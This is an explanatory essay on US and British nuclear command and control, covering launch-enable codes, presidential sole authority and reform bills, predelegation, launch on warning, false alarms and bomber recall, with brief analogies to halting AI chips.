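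When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The Air Force added that a launch requires two separate processes, first unlocking the missile and then commanding it to launch from two control centers, using codes that the centers don't store, according to the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020).

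Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 showed a panel with eight small wheels for entering digits, which crews were to keep at zero in normal conditions. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the wheels, and the checklist had no step for entering a code first. A March 1978 manual added that step, and by then the panel had changed.

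According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change came from a plan to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would work more frequent shifts, so SAC planned to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. To compensate, it removed the "launch enable code" from the control centers and installed panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

These documents support Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew needed no outside code to unlock its missiles, but they leave some doubt about whether the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, so the zeros may only have been the setting at which the panel supplied a code it already held. In that case, the Air Force's denial might be literally true. But its description of codes kept outside the control centers fits the arrangement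 after 1977 and doesn't address the claim about the years before.

The device was a launch-enable system, not a PAL. Blair called it a PAL in 2004, perhaps because McNamara had used the term, but Bellovin points out that it controlled the missile rather than the warhead. SAC's own term for the code supports Bellovin. The episode therefore doesn't show that anyone set the locks inside warheads to zero. Still, without a secret code, the missiles were protected only by launch keys, voting by separate crews and the two-person rule, which Blair says crews were already breaking by sleeping on duty.

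A SAC officer could have defended the arrangement by arguing that an attack might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, and that missiles that couldn't be launched without those codes would deter nobody. The problem was that SAC decided this by itself, while the defense secretary believed that the lock worked. An inspector who only checked that the equipment was installed could have made the same mistake. The inspector would also have needed to check whether a crew could unlock a missile without outside help, and a regulator would need to check the same thing for the operators of locked AI chips.

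Blair had campaigned for working locks since leaving the Air Force in 1974, and in 1977 he published an article with Garry Brewer on the risk that terrorists might seize launch controls. Bellovin says the article prompted a swift official response. SAC's history instead attributes the change to the plan to let crews sleep, which would save money but required a real code.

### Why Britain does without a PAL

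Britain has openly chosen to rely on its crews. Its only nuclear weapons are on submarines that carry US-made Trident missiles. In 1995, the government declined to tell Parliament whether these weapons had PALs (Hansard, 1995). Rear Admiral John Gower, who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, states in *United Kingdom* (2019) that they have none.

In 2007, the BBC reported that a submarine commander could theoretically launch without a code from the prime minister. In AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the ministry argues that PALs are "not relevant" to Trident because a launch requires coordinated work by key members of a crew of 150, who would also need to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. Two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate the launch message and decode it with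 two separate sets of cryptographic material.

This is a reasonable defense against a rogue captain, who couldn't launch alone. It is weaker against a deception that fooled the whole crew, since most of them would rely on the same few officers to tell them the order was genuine.

Gower gives a different reason, Britain's policy of "last resort". Each prime minister writes a secret letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government and its means of sending orders. A captain may open it only after a long and demanding process to establish that this has probably happened. If the missiles needed a code from London, the captain couldn't carry out an order in the letter to retaliate. Each submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch.

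Britain lets its submarines launch without a code because everyone able to supply one might be dead. It accepts a greater risk of unauthorized launch so that the submarines can still act after the government is gone. Speed has little to do with this choice, since British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. The United States can require its submarines to have a code because it has more places to send one from, including airborne command posts.

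### What the lock cannot judge or reverse

A PAL unlocks when it receives the correct code, whatever the reason for the order. If the president orders a disastrous strike and the war room sends that code, the lock opens just as it would for a justified strike.

A PAL gives the most protection before the president authorizes any nuclear use. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US safeguards concentrate on this period, and that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. Separate codes can keep some weapons locked while others are in use, but once a weapon is unlocked, the PAL no longer prevents its crew from using it. If the order changes, commanders can have some weapons relocked while the weapons are still on the ground or aboard an aircraft. A PAL is not designed to relock a bomb after it leaves the aircraft or a missile after it leaves its silo.

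## Why does one person hold launch authority, and should a second have to agree?

Codes and locks can establish that a launch order came from the president, but not that it is wise. US policy leaves that judgment to the president alone. The rule dates to the last days of the Second World War, when President Harry Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan.

### The stop order of August 1945

Truman had little to do with the order that started the bombing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it on July 25, 1945. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, describes Truman's part as informal, spoken agreement to plans already under way. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, points out that the order was also open-ended. After the first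 attack, the air force was to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready, so the bombing would continue until somebody stopped it.

On August 10, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which Knight-Boyle thinks probably influenced him. The Nagasaki attack also seems to have surprised him, according to S-USIH's (2026) review of Wellerstein's later book.

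Marshall's note changed the default from dropping bombs unless someone intervened to dropping none unless the president gave permission. The same choice exists for AI chips, which can run until someone stops them or only while someone permits it.

The note covered the bomb's release but not its shipment to the Pacific. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023) recounts that Groves and Marshall had agreed to hold the shipment until noon on August 13, to give Japan time to surrender. Noon came without word from Japan, and Groves could reach neither Stimson nor Marshall. He and Marshall's deputy both doubted that they had the authority to wait longer. Groves held the material back anyway, admitting that he was exceeding his instructions, and Marshall later told him he was glad. If waiting proved to be a mistake, Groves could still ship the bomb later,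 but nobody could undo a third attack.

Truman was considering a third atomic attack on August 14, 1945, hours before he received Japan's surrender, according to the British account in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

### How a restraint became a way to act fast

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled nuclear weapons mainly by determining who held them. It gave them to a civilian commission, which the president could direct to hand some over to the military. The law did not specify who could order their use, but the military couldn't drop bombs it didn't have. Truman defended this arrangement against repeated requests from the Pentagon. In July 1948, he told his defense secretary that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. According to The President and the Bomb, he let the military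 hold no complete weapons until 1951, and never more than nine.

In May 1948, the United States had no written policy on who could order the use of atomic weapons. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could use them on their own initiative or had to wait for the president or some other official. He wanted this settled in advance so that the question would not delay the response to a sudden attack. That September, the National Security Council's policy paper NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

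Truman's horror at killing civilians plays almost no part in NSC-30. The paper left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president rather than the generals, but advised against deciding in advance whether to use them. It also required the military to be ready to use them promptly, and warned that even a hint that the United States might hold back could provoke Soviet aggression.

In a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue that presidential control was originally meant to ensure the weapons were never used again, and had nothing to do with speed. This fairly describes Truman's motives in August 1945 and his fight to keep the weapons in civilian hands. It fits 1948 less well, because Royall was already worried about delay.

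Under a 1943 pact, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against anyone else. After the war, that commitment was reduced to consultation and then lapsed. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for a written promise of consultation in December 1950, Truman offered only his "desire" to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements had escape clauses. In 1962, for example, the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they would consult them on nuclear use "if time permits".

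Truman's White House claimed in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the bomb. The President and the Bomb notes that no such law existed. Later defenders of the president's sole authority have relied on the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. A president could change the rule with a directive if it rests on policy, but a law limiting it might not survive in court if it rests on the Constitution.

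Keeping nuclear weapons in civilian hands soon stopped being a way to control their use. Newer weapons had their nuclear material sealed inside, so a civilian agency could no longer keep it separately, and officials feared an attack that would leave no time to hand weapons over to the military. When Dwight Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. The president kept sole authority, but the usual argument for it changed. Truman had used it to make nuclear attacks rarer, whereas its defenders now value it mainly because one person can order a response within minutes.

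### What the reforms would change

Reformers propose three main ways to involve other people in the decision. They would require Congress to approve a launch, officials to certify the order, or the president to consult officials first.

| Proposal | Who takes part | When it applies | Can they block the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war | Congress | First use | Yes |
| Certification | Defense secretary and attorney general | First use | Yes |
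| Consultation | Senior officials and leaders of Congress | Any use, if time allows | No |

The best-known bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who is also a sponsor of one of the AI kill-switch bills, have sponsored versions of it in several sessions of Congress. The ban would rely on the officers who receive a launch order, who must refuse it if it is unlawful, and would not physically stop a missile.

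The bill counts a strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies. A launch in response to missiles that had not yet landed might therefore count as first use. The 2019 version's definition, as Whitlark describes it in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, depended on whether an enemy had launched a nuclear attack, which would more clearly include missiles in flight.

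The 2025 wording also involves two more people in retaliation. If the president couldn't reach the secretary or the chairman after a real attack, his response would legally be a first strike and would need a declaration of war. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a future version could avoid it by naming deputies who could confirm the attack.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose a faster check. Before a first strike, the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. Representative Scott Peters introduced a related bill in May 2025 that would have the defense secretary certify both points to Congress.

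Betts and Waxman want to protect the president's authority as well as limit it. They worry that the military might carry out a reckless order, but also that officers might refuse a justified one because they doubt it is genuine or object on moral grounds. Two certificates would give those officers less reason to hesitate. They would also make it harder for hackers, or a disturbed aide with access to the football, to pass off a false order as the president's. Betts and Waxman consider such tampering unlikely because the command system already has overlapping safeguards, but they argue that even small risks need guarding against with nuclear weapons.

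In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn focus on consultation. Under their proposal, a president considering any nuclear use would consult the secretaries of defense and state, the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commander of STRATCOM, as well as the leaders of both parties in Congress when possible. The president would also consult them before retaliating if there were time, but none of them could veto the decision.

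They also suggest that Congress could require its own authorization for first use, unless the country or an ally was under attack or faced an imminent one. A standing council of congressional leaders would meet the president regularly, so that they would not first discuss these questions with him in a crisis. In their 2021 *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority*, consultation had become the core of the proposal. They thought presidential guidance could require consultation without calling anyone's constitutional powers into question.

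All the proposals that include a veto are meant for first use, when the president is usually under less time pressure. But the line between first use and retaliation is hard to draw. Knight-Boyle asks how officials would decide whether the conditions for an exception existed. A broad exception for "imminent" attacks would preserve the president's freedom to react, but he could avoid the check by claiming that an attack was coming. A narrow exception would be harder to abuse but might restrict his response while real missiles were in the air.

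### The case for leaving the decision to one person

The political scientist Whitlark argued in 2019 that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. Reformers answer that the limits they propose would not apply when speed matters most. Moniz and Nunn add that only Russia has enough long-range missiles on high alert to justify such a fast decision. A war with China would probably begin with conventional weapons and develop over days or months.

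Her point about secrecy is harder to answer. A debate in Congress about authorizing a nuclear strike would warn the target, which could then hide its weapons or use them first. Certification by two officials would mostly avoid this problem.

Whitlark's main objection is that limits would weaken deterrence. Adversaries might exploit any doubt that the United States could respond, or even attack first. Allies who no longer trusted US protection might build their own nuclear weapons. Moniz and Nunn accept that deterrence could suffer if Congress had to authorize every nuclear use. But an enemy considering a nuclear attack on the United States would still face a president free to retaliate, if the exception worked as intended.

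The remaining drawback is that requiring a second agreement would weaken threats to use nuclear weapons first. For example, a president might want to threaten an enemy that was destroying an ally's army with conventional weapons. Dumbacher notes that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to keep its commitment to respond to extreme damage. The Markey–Lieu bill would make such a threat depend on Congress, so an enemy could hope that Congress would refuse. Certification would weaken the threat less. How much either would matter is a guess, because an enemy would have to risk its survival on a prediction of what US officials would do.

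A second person might also be dead, out of reach or opposed to the strike. Knight-Boyle warns that any of these could leave the United States unable to respond to an attack. Betts and Waxman avoid most of this danger by exempting enemy attacks and letting designees sign in the secretary's place. But the more designees there are, the easier it would be for a president to find one who agreed with him.

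Choosing the second person is difficult. Defense secretaries owe their jobs to the president, so Knight-Boyle doubts that they would be much of a check. She also objects that a veto would let an unelected official overrule an elected president. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* mentions a proposal to require agreement from the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House. The president can't dismiss either of the other two, and both hold elected office. But the speaker may belong to the opposing party, and assembling all three during a crisis could take too long.

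Sole authority also keeps the decision away from the military and makes it clear to voters whom to blame for it. Betts and Waxman's proposal would preserve much of this clarity, because its two officials would certify facts and law without judging whether the strike was a good idea. That also weakens the check, since a disastrous strike can be lawful, especially in a war. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, considers a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians proportionate if the president can show that it would save 170 million Americans. He worries less about a president who suddenly goes mad in peacetime than about one who acts erratically during a war, when an attorney general would find it easiest to approve the order.

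The declaration-of-war bill has a related weakness. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that a conflict might last for years before a president made an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2025 bill partly addresses this by requiring Congress to expressly authorize the strike, not just declare war. But if Congress authorized a strike early in a war, the president alone would decide when to launch it.

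The Constitution may be the biggest obstacle. Betts and Waxman expect strong objections that a law would interfere with the president's powers as commander in chief. They would prefer that the executive branch adopt certification itself. If a law is needed, they defend it as a way to ensure that the president's orders are properly carried out. A directive would be legally safer but less durable. Knight-Boyle thinks that no president is likely to limit his own authority and that a successor could easily reverse any limits he adopted.

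To improve the present system, Whitlark wants better nuclear education for presidents, who are less and less likely to have experienced the Cold War or served in the military. Even John F. Kennedy, who knew the subject well, was shocked to learn that one Soviet missile landing near an American city could cause 600,000 casualties. She also recommends that leaders hold rehearsals and that the defense secretary and attorney general discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime. For a president unfit to decide, she points to the 25th Amendment, which sets out how to replace an incapacitated president.

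These steps could help a president who wanted to decide well, but they would do little to restrain one who refused advice. The 25th Amendment could hardly take effect in the minutes between a sudden order and a launch. The case for requiring a second person to agree is therefore strongest for a first strike outside a war, when there is time to ask and little legal excuse for haste. It is weakest for retaliation, because the second person could cause a genuine order to fail.

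Many other nuclear-armed countries give a civilian defense chief or the head of the military an important role in the launch decision, according to War on the Rocks, though the details are often unclear. This suggests that a country can share the decision and still deter attacks, but few of those countries have tried to keep hundreds of land-based missiles ready to launch before an attack lands.

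### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice tried to insert themselves into the launch process without a change in the law. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became alarmed by Nixon's behavior. According to Knight-Boyle, Schlesinger instructed military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020) describes a larger "cabal" that also included the White House chief of staff, Alexander Haig.

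Neither Schlesinger nor Kissinger had a legal right to block the order. Launch orders don't pass through the defense secretary, so Schlesinger's instruction would have worked only if the officers on duty had chosen to call him before obeying the president.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took similar steps near the end of Donald Trump's first term. After a mob attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, he told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. *Make Us Safer and Curb the Imperial Presidency* calls his reported efforts "high-stakes improvisation".

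Milley had a better claim to be included than Kissinger did under Schlesinger's plan, because the chairman is supposed to advise the president and is normally invited to the emergency conference. He also asked only for a call, which is less than demanding a right to approve the order. But if the officers had called him, he could only have advised, argued or tried to persuade others to refuse. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, objected that month to headlines suggesting that nobody could lawfully stop a president from using nuclear weapons however he liked. The legal limits it had in mind would have applied whether or not Milley was on the call.

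Neither president ordered a launch, so we don't know whether the officers would have called or what would have happened next. But two senior officials distrusted the formal procedure enough to improvise another. Such improvisation depends on who holds those offices, and a president can appoint people who wouldn't attempt it. It could also obstruct a justified order. Betts and Waxman consider military disobedience an unreliable and constitutionally dangerous safeguard, so they want to give refusal a clear legal basis in advance.

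### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Congress has not passed a law to limit sole authority, although 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with it in a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that after a Senate committee hearing in November 2017, the committee's Republican chairman, Bob Corker, saw no legislative solution, although he had warned that Trump's rhetoric could lead to a world war. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025. The House version was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*.

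Experts who share the concern disagree about what can be done. Dumbacher considers limits on first use more achievable than changes to retaliation, though she thinks the current bills are unlikely to advance. Knight-Boyle reviewed the main proposals in 2025 and found serious drawbacks in all of them. She concluded that sole authority might be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove the risks of sole authority. But a reform could be worth adopting despite its drawbacks. Certification for a peacetime first strike, for example, might delay a launch briefly but prevent a catastrophe.

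Trump's threats against Iran in April 2026 raised the question again. A claim that an officer blocked a nuclear order at that time remains uncorroborated, so it is not evidence that informal checks work. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether the officer refused an unlawful order, as the law requires, or overruled a lawful one.

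## What risks came from making a nuclear response fast?

A surprise attack could prevent a response by killing the people who could order it, or by destroying the missiles before they left their silos. US governments prepared for the loss of the president by giving some commanders authority in advance. They prepared for the loss of the missiles by planning to launch before enemy warheads landed. Both measures made retaliation more certain but also created new ways to start a nuclear war by mistake.

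### Authority given in advance

If only one person can order a launch, a single bomb on Washington might leave nobody to do it. Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this through predelegation, approving instructions in late 1956 that let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. These let the heads of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor, or no way to reach them.

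Eisenhower worried about careless wording. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), he thought that giving a local commander the authority to use nuclear weapons "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president.

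The instructions allowed US commanders to use nuclear weapons first in some cases. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. The secrecy also had a drawback, because predelegation could deter an attack on Washington only if Soviet leaders suspected that it existed.

On January 30, 1961, ten days after John F. Kennedy took office, his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him about these orders. Bundy wrote that a commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that predelegation was not in the US interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental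 launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

### The "Furtherance" orders

The updated orders were code-named "Furtherance". According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), their main purpose was to let commanders launch an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies if nuclear weapons had exploded on US territory and the commanders could reach neither the president nor a successor. Only Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, was exempt.

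*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) calls this response "automatic", which describes its size better than the decision to launch, because commanders still had to confirm the explosions and establish that no one was left to ask. If the president survived, the regular war plan allowed him to spare China, so his death would have made a larger war more likely.

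It wasn't clear who would replace the president. A military aide's notes from March 1964 say that authority would pass to the vice president and then to McNamara. But there was no vice president at the time, and by law the speaker of the House was next in line.

On October 14, 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changes to the orders for nuclear retaliation. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records Defense Secretary Clark Clifford's proposals. Commanders would retaliate against the Soviet Union or China, but not both, and could limit their response to a small or accidental attack. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

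Johnson narrowed the commanders' authority but did not abolish it, and no public document shows that a later president withdrew it completely. Blair's research indicates that some form of predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cites unnamed sources who said that parts of it still existed then. A 2024 Pentagon report quoted by Knight-Boyle reaffirms that the president is the sole authority for nuclear use. This doesn't rule out predelegation, because Eisenhower also kept that authority while delegating its use in an emergency.

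Another solution is to make sure that someone entitled to decide survives. Continuity-of-government plans for this expanded under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and Burr suggests that they may have replaced predelegation. The Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If Soviet leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the missiles. Advance authority to halt AI chips would also address the problem of an unreachable decision-maker, but people could usually reverse a mistaken halt, unlike a mistaken launch.

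### Why silos create a deadline

"Launch under attack" means that the president orders a launch after sensors detect enemy missiles but before the first one lands. "Launch on warning" often means the same thing. The pressure to launch this early comes from keeping missiles in silos, which can't move and whose locations the enemy knows. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began putting several independently aimed warheads on each of its land-based missiles, so that one missile could threaten several silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes this buildup but disputes the conclusion that it left US forces dangerously exposed.

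If the silos are vulnerable, a president who waits for certainty could lose the missiles inside them. Launching sooner could start a war over a computer fault, since nobody can call the missiles back.

The National Security Archive (2019) has collected documents on the long argument over whether to launch on warning. According to one witness, McNamara angrily told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1968, SAC's planners said that launching on warning was the best military response to one kind of Soviet attack but was politically unacceptable. By October 1979, the war plan included a launch-under-attack option.

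Supporters of launch on warning mainly wanted to deter an attack. Harold Brown, who later became Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the Soviet Union would find it risky to attack American missile silos if the missiles might already have been launched. This deterrent would work even if the United States never intended to launch early, as long as Soviet planners couldn't be sure of that. Ronald Reagan's nuclear directive stated that the country would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about how it would respond.

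William Odom, a military officer on Carter's White House staff, urged the administration to drop the option in the fall of 1979. He thought the warning systems weren't good enough to show that the silos were under attack. The missiles would also strike Soviet silos that were already empty, and their explosions could destroy US warheads arriving in a later wave. A 1978 Pentagon study argued that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but shouldn't have to.

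The option might also have failed in the case that worried planners most, an attack that began with missiles from submarines. In a 1981 study of such an attack, the first strikes would hit the command system about three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. No available procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time.

### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

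The main protection against a false warning is to check the infrared satellites against the ground radars. Sunlight might cause a false alarm on a satellite and the moon might cause one on a radar, as it did at a US radar in Greenland in 1960, but neither is likely to affect both systems.

A White House briefing paper from the Nixon years estimated that new warning satellites might produce one false alarm a year. If the radars also produced one a year, and both kinds of alarm came at random, the chance of a false radar alarm following a false satellite alarm within 15 minutes would be about one in 35,000 in a given year. Analysts at the defense contractor McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms "infinitesimal".

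This reasoning has two weaknesses. Independent sensors may still share the computers that combine and distribute their data, so a fault in those computers can make it look as though every sensor has detected an attack. Two sensors can also correctly detect a real rocket that isn't part of an attack. One March evening, US officers held a threat conference after two Soviet missiles were launched from the Kuril Islands, because the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when the officers established that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

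### False alarms in the United States

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's warning center showed a massive Soviet attack. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it matched what officers expected of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missiles. The same picture appeared at SAC's headquarters and the Pentagon, which made a local fault seem less likely. Missile crews went on high alert, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

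NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers couldn't reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the popular story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake as a distortion.

In another disputed story, Odom reportedly woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, by phone at 3 a.m. with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, linked the story to the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The National Security Archive's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile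 Attack* (1980), a White House memo, supports the later date because it describes a threat conference early that morning. Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

The June 1980 alarm came from NORAD's routine messages to other command posts, which normally reported "000" missiles. A computer replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Earlier radars had given only three to seven minutes' warning of submarine launches near the US coast. Bomber crews started their engines, a step they could easily reverse. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the numbers were inconsistent and fit no recognizable plan of attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing unusual and called off the alert.

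NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and on June 6 they produced a similar alarm. Officials blamed a failed 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that tests had not reproduced the failure. That month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued procedures for confirming such warnings before commanders moved forces or raised their readiness.

### False alarms in Moscow

On September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites signaled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at their control center, had perhaps 15 minutes before ground radars could check the warning. By his later account, he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. He reported a false alarm, and the radars detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting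 off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

Accounts that credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war probably go too far. His job was to assess the warning, not to order a launch, and his superiors could have waited for radar data. Specialists cited by the National Security Archive also disagree about Soviet policy. Pavel Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture, while Blair believes that launch on warning became central as the sensors improved. If Blair is right, Petrov's judgment mattered more.

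On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. The rocket resembled a US submarine missile, which could have hit Russia within about 10 or 15 minutes. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It is unclear whether Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch, since relations with the United States were good and a single missile would have been an odd way to begin a war.

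### How close the alarms came to war

Brown told Carter that false alarms would probably happen again, but that human checks left "no chance" of an irreversible response. Decades later, Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* also rejected the claim that the US alarms had nearly caused a war. In all four cases, people found the error before anyone launched a missile.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, and argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Precautions could also have alarmed the other side. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alert had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". When asked whether Soviet officers might respond to a US alert with one of their own, a US defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards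 were as good as American ones.

Four serious alarms that ended harmlessly are also too few to show that the risk was small. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of causing a launch, there would still be an 81 percent chance that none of the four would cause one.

### Waiting for the attack

A president can avoid acting on a false alarm by riding out an attack, which means waiting to see whether any warheads land before responding. Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Waiting would do no harm if the warning was false. If the attack was real, the president would know far more about it before responding, but many Americans might already be dead.

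A known policy of waiting could encourage an attack, because an enemy could expect to find the missiles still in their silos and might hope to destroy them along with the president and the command system. Henry Kissinger answered part of this objection in 1975 by pointing out that the United States could still retaliate with bombers and submarines if it lost its silos. But those forces would also need an order, so the policy depends on someone surviving to send it.

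Under a proposal called "decide under attack", the president would choose a response during the attack but order the military to carry it out at a set later time. The order would stand even if the president were killed, and officers would have time to discover a false alarm. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence. An enemy might hope to use the delay to cut communications, or to threaten more attacks unless the United States canceled its response. Silo-based missiles assigned to the delayed strike might also be destroyed before the launch time.

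These objections are strongest when an attack could destroy most of the means of responding. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*, Moniz and Nunn recommend making US forces less vulnerable to a short-warning attack and giving leaders more than minutes to decide. Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, considered a drastic version of this in 1970. He thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but feared that vulnerable silos might force the country into it. One of his alternatives was to give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. The president would then have no silo missiles to launch before an attack destroyed them, and could take longer to decide as long as someone with authority and a way to reach the submarines survived.

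## Can a nuclear attack be stopped once it has been ordered?

When Truman stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945, the third bomb had not yet left for the Pacific. Stopping an attack already under way is harder, and the chance of success depends on the weapon. Nobody can call back a missile after launch, but a bomber's crew can turn around hours after takeoff. In the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) relied on this to send up its bombers on a warning that might be false. Its procedure is probably the closest nuclear counterpart to a hardware halt.

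### Bombers that turned back by default

SAC kept loaded bombers on its runways with crews ready to take off immediately. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, it aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on this alert at all times. But the bombers would survive a surprise attack only if someone ordered them into the air before the first weapons landed. In the 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force's chief of staff warned that this might not happen, because early warning was marginal, the country had no rapid way to reach a decision, and authority to launch the alert force was lacking.

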